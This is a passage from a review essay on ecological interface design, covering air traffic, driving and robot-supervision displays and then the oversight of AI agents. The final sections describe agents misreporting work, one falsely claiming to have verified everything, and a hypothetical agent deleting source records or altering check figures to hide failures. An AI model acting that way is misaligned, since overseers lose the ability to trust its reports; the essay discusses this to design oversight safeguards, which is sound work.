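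3. It shifts this triangle by B's velocity. A's motion relative to B is A's velocity minus B's, so adding B's velocity gives the velocities that A itself must avoid.
4. It draws a ring around A. Direction on the ring stands for heading, and distance from the centre stands for speed, from the slowest A can fly to the fastest. Only the part of the triangle inside the ring matters.
5. It repeats this for the other aircraft. Any part of the ring that no triangle covers is safe.

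The half-angle is 30° when B is 10 miles away, about 14° at 20 miles and about 7° at 40, so a wide triangle means the other aircraft is close.

In an invented example, A flies north and B flies west, both at 240 knots (nautical miles an hour), and each is 20 miles from the point where their paths cross. They are 28.3 miles apart, which makes the triangle's half-angle about 10°. If A can fly at 180 to 240 knots, the triangle covers that whole range on its present heading. A cannot avoid the conflict by slowing down, because it would have to drop to 167 knots, which is below its minimum speed. An immediate turn of about 21° either way would avoid the conflict, and a right turn would take A behind B.

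The diagram doesn't choose between the safe options. A controller may prefer the smallest turn, the shortest route or a wider margin.

### Advice based on wrong positions

The triangles can be wrong even when the radar positions are accurate. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues studied a set-up in which radar supplied the aircraft positions on the screen, but the aircraft's own broadcasts supplied the data for the triangles. Field studies have found errors of up to 7.5 nautical miles in these broadcasts, mostly because the reported position lags behind the aircraft. The triangle then points to where the aircraft used to be, so a gap that looks safe may lead to a conflict.

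A controller can notice that a triangle and its aircraft don't line up, but the mismatch is harder to see when the aircraft are farther apart. If B is crossing at right angles to the line between the two aircraft, a lag of 7.5 miles shifts the direction of the triangle by about 37° at 10 miles and by less than 9° at 50. In heavy traffic, overlapping triangles make the mismatch even harder to see. The designers therefore made the means-ends links explicit. Clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle.

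They tested this with 16 students and staff from their own department. All knew the diagram, but none had worked as an air traffic controller. All 16 used the diagram, and eight also had the explicit links. Participants monitored a computer that gave four pieces of advice in each run, either to resolve a conflict or to send an aircraft to its exit point. Participants could accept or reject each piece of advice, and if they did neither within 30 seconds, the computer carried it out.

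Each participant did runs with simple and complex traffic, with and without a fault. In the fault runs, one aircraft's reported position lagged by 7.5 miles, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if the participant identified the aircraft and explained the error.

| Measure | Effect of the explicit links |
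|---|---|
| Diagnosis of the fault, complex traffic | Significantly better |
| Diagnosis of the fault, simple traffic | No significant difference |
| Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice | No significant difference |
| Response time, simple traffic with a fault | Significantly longer |
| Diagrams opened, simple traffic with a fault | Significantly more |
| Workload | No significant difference |

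The theory predicts the better diagnosis, since the links matter most when a person cannot match triangles to aircraft by eye. But the evidence is fragile, because each group had eight people and the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.046). It would not be significant after correcting for testing simple and complex traffic separately.

Diagnosing the fault also did not reliably lead people to reject the advice based on it, and both groups often accepted wrong advice. Some participants noticed an error but mistook it for a sideways one, which would have made the advice inefficient but not unsafe. They accepted the advice, adjusted it, and had to make further corrections later. Only three people worked out the quickest way to use the links, which was to click first on the triangles near the advised course. Two of them rejected most of the wrong advice.

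### Judgement or a wish for control

More surprisingly, most participants tried to take over from the computer even when there was no fault. The simulator let them control an aircraft only after the computer had given advice about it, whether they accepted or rejected it. Ten of the 16, including most of those with explicit links, used the accept and reject buttons mainly to unlock aircraft. "Accept" was easier to reach, which may have made acceptance even more common.

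Overriding the advice could reflect independent judgement or misplaced rejection of good advice. A person who is judging the advice should override it much more often when it is wrong. Each participant received 10 correct and 6 wrong pieces of advice. A participant who overrides 5 of the wrong ones and 2 of the correct ones would catch as many errors as one who overrides 5 of the wrong ones and 8 of the correct ones, but only the first participant's decisions would depend on the quality of the advice. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues describe behaviour closer to the second participant's.

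Not every override was a mistake, however. Most conflicts have several safe solutions, and the explicit links helped people see more of them. Participants with the links gave more instructions to change speed, which suggests that they were finding their own solutions. Some wanted to move a different aircraft from the one in the advice, but the simulator did not allow this, so they steered the aircraft they did control into conflict with distant ones and resolved those conflicts later. This was a poor strategy that the experiment's rules encouraged.

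Taking over created extra work even when it was safe. In runs without a fault, participants gave about 55 percent more instructions than necessary, and a real controller has to agree each one with a pilot. The researchers could have learned more by comparing the result of each override with the result of following the advice, which they could have calculated because the advice was scripted.

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues see a dilemma in displays that show every workable action, which help people check the computer's advice but also give them more reasons to disagree with it. One of their suggestions is to match the advice to the way each controller prefers to work. That would probably reduce disagreement, but it could also make wrong advice harder to catch, because it would look like the controller's own idea.

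### Showing where cruise control stops coping

Drivers often misunderstand what adaptive cruise control can do. In research for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, only two participants knew that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. Nilsson found in 1995 that drivers approaching a stationary queue failed to brake because they believed the system would handle it.

In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) designed a display for a system that could use only a third of the car's braking power, or 0.28 g. If the car is travelling at 30 metres a second, 45 metres behind another doing a steady 24 metres a second, the system needs to brake at only about 0.04 g to match its speed in time. If the car ahead is doing a steady 10 metres a second, the required braking is about 0.45 g, which exceeds the system's limit but not the driver's.

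The display combines three variables into one yellow shape:

- **Time headway** is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. It sets the height of the shape on the screen, and the shape sinks as the gap shrinks.
- **Time to collision** is the distance divided by the closing speed. The shape grows taller as this time gets shorter.
- **Closing speed** sets the width.

The shape is a downward-pointing triangle, like a yield sign, when the driver is catching up or both cars are travelling at the same speed. It becomes a trapezoid when the car ahead is pulling away. The shape grows in both directions as a collision approaches, so it resembles the looming image of a real obstacle. Dashed lines mark the system's limits, and when the shape crosses the triangular ones, the system has reached 0.28 g. In rain, which weakens the radar signal, the yellow fades towards grey. If the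 radar loses the car ahead, the shape freezes.

Twenty-four drivers took part in a simulator test, some with this display and some without it. They drove in rain and in heavy traffic, with and without cruise control available, while answering spoken questions about restaurants. In traffic, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers with the display braked sooner and more often, kept a longer gap, and had no collisions, while drivers without it had five. In rain, the display made no significant difference to braking, perhaps because drivers used the cruise control so little that it seldom failed.

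When cruise control was working properly, drivers in both groups used it about two-thirds of the time. The display therefore seems to have helped drivers step in when necessary without discouraging them from using the automation in general. The air traffic experiment could not clearly distinguish these two effects. The display shows a limit of the automation as well as the traffic, so a driver has a specific reason to take over.

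The comparison favored the display because Seppelt and Lee tested it against no display. They had some reason to do so, since ordinary dashboards at the time showed little more than the chosen speed and gap, but a simple warning might also have prevented collisions. There were only five collisions, and if a collision was equally likely in either group, all five would fall in the same group about 6 percent of the time. A driver who used cruise control throughout one of the 20-minute drives would have encountered 44 failures, so these drivers had far more practice at stepping in than anyone gets on the road.

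The designers could draw the dashed lines because engineers had chosen the braking limit and knew its value. Rain was harder to show because nobody can say exactly when it will stop a radar from detecting objects, so the designers could only use the fading colour to warn drivers to be more careful.

### Displays in the driver's line of sight

Drivers have little time to study a shape on the dashboard. Lee, Hoffman and colleagues thought it impossible to predict how drivers would respond to ecological displays, so in *Application of ecological interface design to driver support systems* they compared three of them with a traditional display in two experiments.

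Later designers have put the graphics on the windscreen. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* (Ma, Li and Zuo, 2024) reviews several examples. Kim and colleagues warned drivers about pedestrians by projecting a virtual shadow, which worked better than drawing a box around the person. Schewe and colleagues compared two ecological speedometers. The flat one helped drivers hold their speed more accurately, while the three-dimensional one helped them stay in their lane, so the better choice depends on whether speed or lane errors matter more.

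Ma and colleagues built warnings for five kinds of situation, including some with several hazards at once, and tested them in a static simulator. They report that drivers understood and responded to these warnings faster than with existing designs, and with less mental effort. Their system warns drivers who must then respond themselves, whereas a driver supervising a self-driving car also needs to know whether the car has detected the hazard and what it is about to do.

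### One person and several robots

A person who supervises a team of robots can't look at everything about each one. In *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, Butters, Jonasson and Pawar (2021) tested an interface that hid some of the information, filtering it by type, by distance from the viewer, or by both. Twenty-six people each directed nine robots in virtual reality. Some robots explored, some inspected objects, and others recharged or repaired their teammates.

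Participants disliked filtering by distance, and filtering by type made no significant difference compared with showing everything. They did not need a filter for this task, so the experiment doesn't show that filters are useless. Butters and colleagues concluded that future tasks should be hard enough to overwhelm people who have no filter.

The idea of constraints suggests why such filters can fail, although the interface was not an ecological display. A robot with a nearly empty battery needs attention however far away it is. Filtering by type can also separate facts that a person needs to combine. For example, a robot with 20 percent of its battery left that uses 1 percent every 10 metres can travel 200 metres, so it will not reach a charger 250 metres away. A supervisor who sees only battery levels or only the map will miss this. A circle around each robot on the map, showing how far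 it can still travel, would let the supervisor see at once which robots had no charger in reach.

Research on controlling robots and drones gives some support for showing information where it applies. Butters and colleagues describe a study by Hedayati and colleagues in which people flew a drone with its camera picture overlaid on their view of the scene. They performed better than with existing systems, which make operators look back and forth between the drone and a separate screen. In another study, a virtual reality interface for up to three robots improved operators' awareness of the situation without adding to their workload. Neither study tested whether a supervisor could catch a robot's bad decision.

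### Taking the display away

Automation gives people less practice at the job they may have to take over, so it matters whether they learn anything lasting from an ecological display. In the six-month DURESS studies, some students used the display without thinking about what it showed, and learned little about the plant. They had received no initial training, and the researchers judged their knowledge partly from instructions the students wrote afterwards, which may not have matched what they did.

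In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid both problems. They taught 16 aerospace students five standard ways to resolve a conflict between two aircraft, such as turning the slower aircraft to pass behind the faster one. Half the students also trained with the solution space diagram, which shows that this rule works because there is usually more free space on the side that leads behind the faster aircraft. On the second day, the researchers took the diagram away. After more practice, all the students thought aloud while handling five short scenes on an ordinary radar screen. Each scene had three aircraft, and in some the third made the standard solution unsafe.

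The researchers excluded one unusual participant from each group, which left seven in each. The groups did not differ significantly in how well or how quickly they recognised and resolved conflicts. In one unfamiliar scene, three of the seven students who had trained without the diagram chose the wrong solution, compared with one of the seven who had used it, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

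The groups differed more clearly in their routes, as students who had trained with the diagram added significantly less distance to the flights in four of the five scenes. They also reasoned more about goals, such as getting an aircraft back on course, instead of stopping once they had found a rule that fitted. The researchers classified 11 of this group's 35 attempts as knowledge-based reasoning, compared with 4 of the other group's 35.

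These students could evidently still manage without the display, and they seem to have kept a broader view of the task. But experienced controllers try to keep their workload down, and extra reasoning would add to it. Borst, Visser and colleagues concede that some of the extra reasoning may have come from confusion after the diagram disappeared. A study with two days of training also can't show how losing the diagram would affect a controller who had relied on it for years.

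In a larger study, novices performed better while using an ecological display than while using a conventional one. In *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts' and Novices' Decision-Making*, Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues (2022) gave 45 students a simplified conventional display and one of two ecological displays that included changes of height as well as heading. On ten questions about the traffic, the typical student made 1 or 1.5 errors with an ecological display and 4 or 5 with the conventional one. Students also resolved conflicts faster with the ecological displays. Twelve students tried to move on with a conflict still unresolved when using the conventional display, compared with one when using an ecological display.

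The conventional display gave no help with finding solutions, so some advantage for the new display was to be expected. The researchers also left out seven students for being slow, and slow students may find a new display hardest to use. Zohrevandi and colleagues suggest that such displays could help train controllers, but they never took the displays away, so their results don't show what students had learned from using them.

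## Judging the evidence across fields

Results from control rooms, hospitals, cockpits and cars are hard to combine because the trials tested different displays, measured different outcomes and often compared the new display with a poor one. Four reviews cover several fields, but people who design ecological displays wrote three of them, and the fourth counts designs without evaluating how well they worked.

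### The four reviews

Vicente concluded in *Ecological Interface Design: Progress and Challenges* (2002) that ecological displays improve performance in situations that call for problem solving. The Halden nuclear trial, published in 2008, only partly supports this, because the displays' advantage disappeared once an alarm had sounded and crews had to decide what to do.

Bennett and Flach (2019), in *Ecological Interface Design: Thirty-Plus Years of Refinement, Progress, and Potential*, reviewed a targeted selection of experiments. They call ecological interface design "remarkably successful" where physical laws govern the work, as in process control. They also find that researchers have largely ignored work governed by people's intentions, such as searching for information, and that few have studied displays for senses other than sight. Bennett helped to design the RAPTOR army display, and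 Flach co-wrote the paper on the energy display for pilots, so both had a stake in the method's success. The conclusions of a targeted review also depend heavily on which experiments the reviewers pick.

In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) discuss usability concerns and misconceptions that arose in their own and others' projects. They want designers to focus on the general lessons rather than the label, and they expect the word "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrate on supporting "productive thinking". If they are right, the evidence will become harder to collect because reviewers will no longer be able to find the studies by searching for that word.

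McIlroy and Stanton (2015), in *Ecological interface design two decades on*, searched for designs published since Vicente and Rasmussen's 1992 paper. McIlroy (2016), in *Encouraging Eco-Driving*, gives the details of the search and lists 75 designs. To qualify, a paper had to use the term "ecological interface design" and present a design as well as an analysis. Papers about the same display counted as one entry, including those that only tested it, so the many DURESS experiments add almost nothing to the total. Aviation has the most entries, with 16, followed by medicine with 12, but these counts don't measure whether the method helped.

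Web searches turn up no meta-analysis of ecological displays and no later systematic review, although a specialist database may contain one. A meta-analysis converts the results of many trials to a common scale and averages them, usually giving larger trials more weight. The nearest example addresses a different question. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay versus Separate Displays* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) pooled 82 results from 17 studies that compared information overlaid on a single display with information shown separately, for instance on a tablet. The literature on ecological displays seems large enough for a meta-analysis.

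### How loosely designers use the method

Nearly all the designers on McIlroy's list report some kind of work domain analysis, but the analyses vary widely. The designers of one nuclear display used a three-level hierarchy and did not describe the usual means-ends links. Hilliard and Jamieson based an energy-monitoring display on strategies analysis instead. The designers of a tide display acknowledged that theirs was not a pure example of the method.

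The skills, rules, knowledge (SRK) levels are missing from 30 of the 75 entries, or 40 percent. Only 21 entries refer to showing the user a model of the whole system, which is Vicente and Rasmussen's third principle. Some projects may have used these ideas without reporting them. McIlroy found that 74 percent of entries from peer-reviewed journals cited the SRK levels, compared with 46 percent of those from conference papers and other reports, which often have less space. But a designer who had relied on the levels to choose the graphics would probably have mentioned them. Burns, Kuo and Ng, who designed a display for managing computer networks, said they had adapted graphics that worked in other fields.

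If such a display does well in a trial, it is unclear how much the method contributed, because designers may have taken the content from the hierarchy and the graphics from elsewhere.

### Nine trials side by side

The trials below come from several fields and show how much the conditions varied. Because they are only examples, the number of favourable results among them can't be used to judge the literature as a whole.

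| Field | Participants | Comparison display | Event | Outcome measured | Result with the ecological display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process control (DURESS, first experiment) | 24 students | Pipe diagram with fewer values | Faults without warning | Diagnosis | Better |
| Process control (DURESS, six months) | 6 people | Pipe diagram with fewer values | Routine and non-routine faults | Detection and diagnosis | Better |
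| Nuclear (Halden) | 6 licensed crews | Traditional set and improved set | With and without procedures | Experts' scores | Better only before the alarm, without a procedure |
| Nuclear (Leningrad) | 6 licensed operators | Conventional panels | Control of drum level | Time and errors | Better |
| Anaesthesia (Jungk, 2000) | 8 anaesthetists with the new display | Ordinary monitor | Serious blood loss | Detection | Worse |
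| Aviation (energy display) | 7 pilots | Same tunnel with speed markers | Ordinary approaches | Energy control and workload | Better control, higher workload |
| Air traffic control (explicit links) | 16 students and staff | Same diagram without the links | False aircraft position | Diagnosis and use of advice | Better diagnosis in complex traffic only |
| Driving (cruise control) | 24 drivers | No display | Braking beyond the system's limit | Braking and collisions | Better |
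| Army command (RAPTOR) | 16 officers | Version of the existing interface | Planned attack and raid | Situation reports | Better |

Most of the results are favourable, but the method is mainly meant to help people handle events that nobody foresaw, and only about half of these trials included a problem for which people had no ready answer. The other trials show that an ecological display can also help with ordinary work, as many other kinds of display can.

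### More information or better graphics

Extra information accounts for some, but not all, of the gains from ecological displays. Ham and Yoon's students benefited from added functions shown only as text. Trials that give every display the same data can rule out the effect of extra information, and in Burns's coal plant experiment, which did so, the arrangement of the data still made a difference.

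A supporter can fairly reply that choosing the information is half of the method. The question then is whether a less laborious analysis would have led designers to the same information. The best evidence that it would not comes from the petrochemical project in which Jamieson and colleagues used both work domain and task analysis. McIlroy quotes their conclusion that the two produced "largely complementary" lists of what operators needed to know. A stronger test, which none of the nine trials ran, would give two teams the same plant and sensors but different methods of analysis, then display both sets of variables in the same plain style.

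The graphics may also account for most of the benefit, with the hierarchy adding little. Buttigieg and colleagues improved a bar graph by giving it an emergent feature, without analysing a whole work domain, and several medical displays helped clinicians although their designers had built no hierarchy. To test this, researchers would need two equally skilled graphics teams, only one of which had the hierarchy. The Halden trial came closest because its improved comparison displays also had some configural graphics, but they kept the piping diagrams, so they differed from the ecological displays in more than the analysis behind them.

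### Weak comparisons and interested designers

Many of the comparison displays in the table were easy to beat. A fairer test would use a rival display designed by someone who wants it to win. Halden's improved set comes closest to this, and the benefit there was narrow. This may mean that weak comparisons inflated the other results, but the trials differ in so many ways that this is only a suspicion.

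In all nine trials, the researchers had designed or revised the ecological display themselves or worked with the people who had. Even so, some reported unfavourable results. Jungk's team reported that anaesthetists using its display missed a serious bleed, and Reising and Sanderson reported that theirs lost its advantage when sensors were scarce. But designers know which faults their display shows well, and this can influence their choice of scenarios even if they try to be fair. To rule this out, an independent team would have to take a finished display, choose its own faults and repeat the comparison. That would take much less work than designing a new display, so it is surprising that the table contains no such trial.

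### Small trials and missing results

None of the trials in the table had more than 24 participants. Trials this small can miss real benefits and tend to overestimate the ones they detect.

Suppose an ecological display improves diagnosis by half a standard deviation, a respectable gain, and 100 teams each test it with eight people per group. At the usual 5 percent threshold, only about 15 teams would find a significant improvement. With groups this small, a difference has to reach about 1.07 standard deviations to be significant, so each of those 15 teams would report more than twice the true benefit. The other 85 might conclude that the display had failed. A team would need about 64 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the real gain.

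If journals published only the 15 successes, readers would see consistent, impressive evidence for a display with a modest real benefit. Nobody can tell how far this has happened with ecological displays. McIlroy's list includes prototypes that were only described or only evaluated in a focus group, so readers cannot tell from the number of designs how many trials took place, let alone how many went unreported. Researchers could address this by registering each trial and its main outcome in advance. They could also use a meta-analysis to check whether smaller trials report larger benefits, which is a common sign that unfavourable results are missing.

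Measuring many outcomes causes a similar problem. In a study of fuel-efficient driving, McIlroy ran 111 statistical tests on what drivers said while thinking aloud, and two were significant. Since chance alone would produce five or six, he tentatively concluded that the groups did not differ. Trials of displays often report several measures for each phase and scenario, and their significant results need the same caution.

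### What could count against a process

Supporters often object that critics judge ecological design by particular screens. *What does an ‘Ecological Interface’ look like?* makes this case with four displays that look very different: DURESS, the energy display for pilots, RAPTOR and a display of heart disease risk. According to the essay, they are ecological because their designers analysed the work thoroughly, showed details together with the relations between them, and let people explore their options instead of making them follow one procedure. Users can often change part of the display to see what would happen before they commit to an action.

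This is a reasonable definition, but outsiders can't always tell whether a display meets it. In the essay, the analysis is the most important requirement, yet McIlroy notes that the two papers on the heart disease display mention a work analysis without presenting any of its results. He was stricter about his own design, an accelerator pedal that vibrates when drivers can save fuel by easing off. People responded well to it in a simulator, but he did not call it an ecological interface because he had used only one of the three principles.

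The ecological label matters most when a trial goes badly. Jungk's team said its anaesthesia display followed the philosophy of ecological design but did not specifically mention a work domain analysis. A supporter of the method could therefore discount the missed bleeding as evidence against it, but would then also have to discount the team's earlier success. Reviewers need to decide which displays qualify as ecological before they look at the results.

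Supporters of the method can blame any failure on a poor analysis. Wong's ambulance hierarchy produced poor results, and there were good grounds for blaming mistakes in the way he drew it, but people looked for those mistakes only after seeing the results. If people find a mistake in every hierarchy that does poorly and don't examine the successful ones as closely, no result can count against the method. Independent analysts should therefore check each hierarchy before anyone tests the display.

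The essay also says that the aim is to shape operators' mental models rather than match their existing ones. Most pilots, for instance, were sceptical about the energy display, which took its central idea from engineers who design automatic controls. On this view, operators' initial dislike of a display is no evidence against it, and by the same reasoning their approval is weak evidence for it. If the claim is right, long use of a display should give people a better understanding that lasts after they stop using it. If repeated trials of adequate size found no such improvement, there would be good reason to doubt this part of the theory.

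Testing the process as a whole requires a different experiment, with design teams as its subjects. A trial that compares one ecological display with one rival tests only one team's work on each side, however many operators take part, and the better display may simply have had better designers. Researchers could instead randomly assign, say, 20 teams to ecological design or another established method, with equal time, money and sensors. Operators would then use all 20 displays to deal with faults that none of the teams had known about. If the ecological teams' displays did no better on average, even though independent experts had approved their analyses beforehand, that would be strong evidence against the method. If they did better only when their designers had also measured more variables, a company would have reason to buy the sensors without building an abstraction hierarchy. None of the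 four reviews reports an experiment of this kind.

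## Applying the method to AI systems whose workings are unknown

Engineers who design a display for a power station know the physical laws that govern its water and steam, but nobody has a comparable account of how a large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, arrives at an answer. In 1992 Vicente and Rasmussen wrote that designers cannot build an abstraction hierarchy without knowing the constraints that govern the system. They also wrote that any kind of constraint will do in principle, as long as designers can describe it and show it on a display. Whether the method can help people oversee AI therefore depends on what the hierarchy describes.

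### Three things a hierarchy could describe

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so it can carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or placing orders. A designer could build a hierarchy of the domain the agent acts in, the limits of its assigned role, or the model's internal workings.

The domain consists of the accounts, files, stock or program code that the agent changes. People built most of these things, and the rules that govern them do not depend on AI. A ledger has to balance whether a clerk or an agent makes the entries. *Examining the Interface Design of Tidyverse* (2025) applies ecological interface design to packages for the statistical language R and treats the grammar behind a charting package as its work domain. The packages are not AI, but they show that software can be a work domain.

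The agent's role includes its permissions, its budget and the actions that need a person's approval. These limits are intentional constraints, so a designer can list them, and software can enforce some of them. A permission that blocks deletion works regardless of what the model generates, but a written instruction not to delete anything works only if the model follows it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers already set some controls before an agent starts work. But an agent can stay within every limit and still do the job badly, so a display that showed only its role would miss many failures.

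The model's internals fail the 1992 test even though developers can record every number in the network and know the arithmetic that connects the numbers. The network carries out that arithmetic correctly whether its answer is right or wrong, so a wrong answer breaks none of the equations. A designer would need relations that hold while the model works as intended and break when it does not. If researchers discover some of these relations, designers can display them, but a hierarchy that is missing most of them cannot cover faults that nobody foresaw.

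### An agent that loses 40 records

The following illustration uses invented figures. A company has an AI agent move 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, and the agent reports success. The display takes its figures from the databases and from the new database's own list of rejected records. It shows 9,940 records written and 20 rejected. The balance is

*M* = *N* − *W* − *R*

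where *N* is the number of records at the start, *W* the number written, *R* the number rejected and *M* the number missing. Here *M* = 10,000 − 9,940 − 20 = 40. Forty records are missing whatever the agent's report claims, and the supervisor can see this without knowing how the model produced the report.

| Level | In the migration | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Every customer has a correct record in the new database | 60 customers without one |
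| Abstract function | Balances of records and of money in customers' accounts | 40 records missing |
| Generalized function | Reading, converting, checking and writing records | 10,000 read, 9,960 converted, 9,940 written |
| Physical function | Databases, conversion program and network; permissions of the agent's account | Old database: read only. New database: read and write |
| Physical form | Servers and files that hold the data | Location of each missing record |

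The permissions belong with the equipment because, like the capacity of a valve, they limit what it can do. The reasons for them belong higher up. For example, access to the old database is read-only to protect customers' data. The table leaves out the agent and its tasks, such as "convert the next batch", because the balance would be the same if a person did the work.

A supervisor can follow the abstraction hierarchy down to the cause of a problem. If the counts show that 40 records disappeared during conversion, the display can list the missing records by their identifiers. If all 40 came from one file in an outdated format, the supervisor can start with that file.

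The record count can miss errors. If the agent also writes 40 of the other records twice, the new database holds 9,980 and the balance closes, although 40 customers are still missing. Counting distinct customer numbers would reveal this. Comparing the total money in the two databases would reveal a changed amount, but not two amounts swapped between customers. The computer can find a swap only by comparing the records one by one. If the computer calculates the rejections instead of counting them, as with the outflow in DURESS, the display shows 60 rejected and none missing.

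Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe a small discrepancy of this kind in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They had people supervise a web-browsing agent, and one task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. In one run, the agent's log recorded three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Showing a count taken from the cart beside the log would have made the error plain.

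### Work with no balance to check

In another task in the same study, an agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong, most often because the agent had estimated a child's price that it could not find. A display could check the arithmetic, but that check would not show that the price was a guess.

Open research has the same problem on a larger scale. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that gave the correct title of an essay but claimed, without support in its records, to have independently verified every condition in the question. Many of the AI configurations tested as error-finders reported no error in this case, apparently because the final answer was right.

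Designers can still find some smaller relations to check. A cited paper should exist, a quotation should appear in its source, and a claimed check should match a recorded action. In *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, Simões-Marques (2026) reports that language models he consulted for the paper invented titles and attributed real ideas to the wrong papers. A computer could catch the invented titles by searching a library catalogue, but someone would have to read the papers to catch the wrong attributions. None of these checks shows whether the agent overlooked a better source or drew a sound conclusion. Personal advice, such as whether to change jobs, may involve nothing that can be counted.

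A partial display could even make people worse at finding errors. In a later experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often checked the parts of an answer that were easy to verify, such as calculations, and missed errors elsewhere. People who worked from incomplete fault trees had likewise neglected the missing branches. A display for research should therefore mark the claims nobody has checked, so that readers don't assume the successful checks cover the whole answer.

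The purpose at the top of the hierarchy may also be unsettled. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes, but decided that five were enough. Others changed their goals after seeing early results. A display can show that one recipe is missing, but the user has to decide whether that matters.

### When the agent can change the evidence

Suppose the agent in the migration has permission to edit the old database and deletes the 40 records it failed to move. The records in the old database would then total 9,960, which equals the 9,940 written plus the 20 rejected, so the screen would no longer show the loss.

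An agent might alter a figure used in a check as part of a badly planned clean-up, or because its training rewarded it for passing such checks. The second possibility makes agents harder to monitor than faulty sensors, because an agent trained to pass a check may alter exactly the figure that would expose a failure, whereas a sensor's faults don't depend on what its reading would reveal.

The company can protect the evidence by counting the records before the agent starts, then storing the count and a backup where the agent's account has no write access. This works only if the agent cannot change its own permissions. The analyst should therefore include the permission system, the stored count and the backup in the work domain, even though they are not part of the customer data.

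### Too many actions, too little knowledge

At 50 records a second, the whole migration takes 200 seconds. Nobody could approve each record in that time, but one balance summarises all 10,000. The balance may still come too late if the agent does something irreversible, such as emailing each customer as soon as it has processed their record. In that case, software should hold the emails until the balance closes.

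A supervisor with many agents may be unable to keep up even with the warnings. If 20 agents each take three actions a minute, they take 3,600 an hour, and spending 10 seconds checking each one would take 10 hours. If a display flags only 1 percent of these actions and each flag takes two minutes to investigate, the supervisor would still need 72 minutes to investigate the flags from each hour.

Summaries also take effort to interpret. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) describes stock traders who moved from making trades to monitoring automated ones. The traders could not follow the trades in real time, so they monitored them at a more abstract level. Processing that information took extra effort, and they missed more trades while doing so.

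Vicente and Rasmussen assumed that operators would be highly skilled, but people often use an agent for work they cannot do themselves. Someone who knows little about databases can see that 40 records are missing, but may not know that running the migration again could create duplicates. According to Simkute and colleagues, less experienced programmers are especially likely to skim AI-generated code. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends giving people oversight duties only if they have the necessary time, training, authority and expertise. A good display can reduce the time they need, but cannot give them the authority to stop an agent.

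### When the model changes but the work stays the same

Vicente and Rasmussen's argument for displays that operators can read by eye also depends on operators having years of practice with one process, but AI models change much faster than power stations. For example, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o in their second study and GPT-5 in their third.

A supporter of the method can reply that the work domain may outlast the AI model. If a bank replaces the model that processes its payments, the accounts still have to balance, and staff can keep the display they know. Rasmussen and colleagues' model of a hospital likewise still applied after changes in who did what.

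This reply is convincing for stable, repeated work such as payments, stock control or hospital admissions. It is weaker for a database migration, which a company may do once in several years, and for a software project whose structure changes every day. Supervisors also learn from experience where a particular system tends to fail. A new model may fail in different places, so they would have to relearn when to be suspicious, although they could still use the balances.

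When a task is rare, a designer cannot assume that the supervisor has learned to read a graphical display at a glance, so the words "40 records missing" may work better than an unfamiliar shape. The designer would still use the work domain analysis to decide what to count.

### Proposals for ecological displays of AI

In 2024, Simkute and colleagues proposed ecological interface design for generative AI. Their main example was Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They wanted such tools to show how a suggestion would affect code elsewhere in the program. They also suggested arranging suggestions by level of abstraction, from an outline of the solution down to working code, so programmers could choose the level they needed. They drew on research about older kinds of automation and did not test a display of their own.

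Part of their proposal is that an AI system should behave consistently with users' existing mental models and preferences, whereas ecological displays are meant to correct those models where they are wrong. Showing a suggestion's effects on the rest of the program is closer to the original method, because those effects exist whether or not the programmer expects them.

Simões-Marques proposes a display for agents that replaces the usual "Processing..." bar with a live map of how the agent has divided its goal into sub-goals. His hierarchy has four levels: the user's intent, the agent's planning, its tools and actions, and the code and data flows that carry them out. The agent would have to submit its interpretation of the sub-goals for approval before acting. He does not report testing this design.

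The map could reveal a misunderstood request early, but it mostly describes the agent's activity. The planning level would be empty if the agent were switched off, so by the test for common mistakes, that level contains tasks rather than functions of the work domain. In the migration, the map could show "read, convert, write" as complete while 40 records were missing. Approving the plan would not prevent this either. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single command.

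Other designers have started from the needs of overseers. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with psychologists and computer scientists, reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade badly.

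The groups then drew paper prototypes of better interfaces. Faas and colleagues combined the results with a theory of satisfying work to produce 12 design considerations. They did not use ecological interface design or test whether the prototypes helped people find errors. A work domain analysis could add to their approach. For example, if two students gave the same answer and received different marks, at least one mark is wrong, and a computer could show such pairs to the overseer.

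### Experiments with other displays

Web searches in October 2026 turned up no controlled test of an ecological display for overseeing language models or AI agents, although one may exist. The closest experiments tested displays that share some of the method's ideas.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. If the user wanted a train fare for a Friday, for instance, the agent had to search for Friday trains. A green tick marked each completed requirement, and links led to the evidence in the agent's record of its actions. Twelve people judged answers with this display and with an ordinary record of the agent's actions.

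| Measure | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
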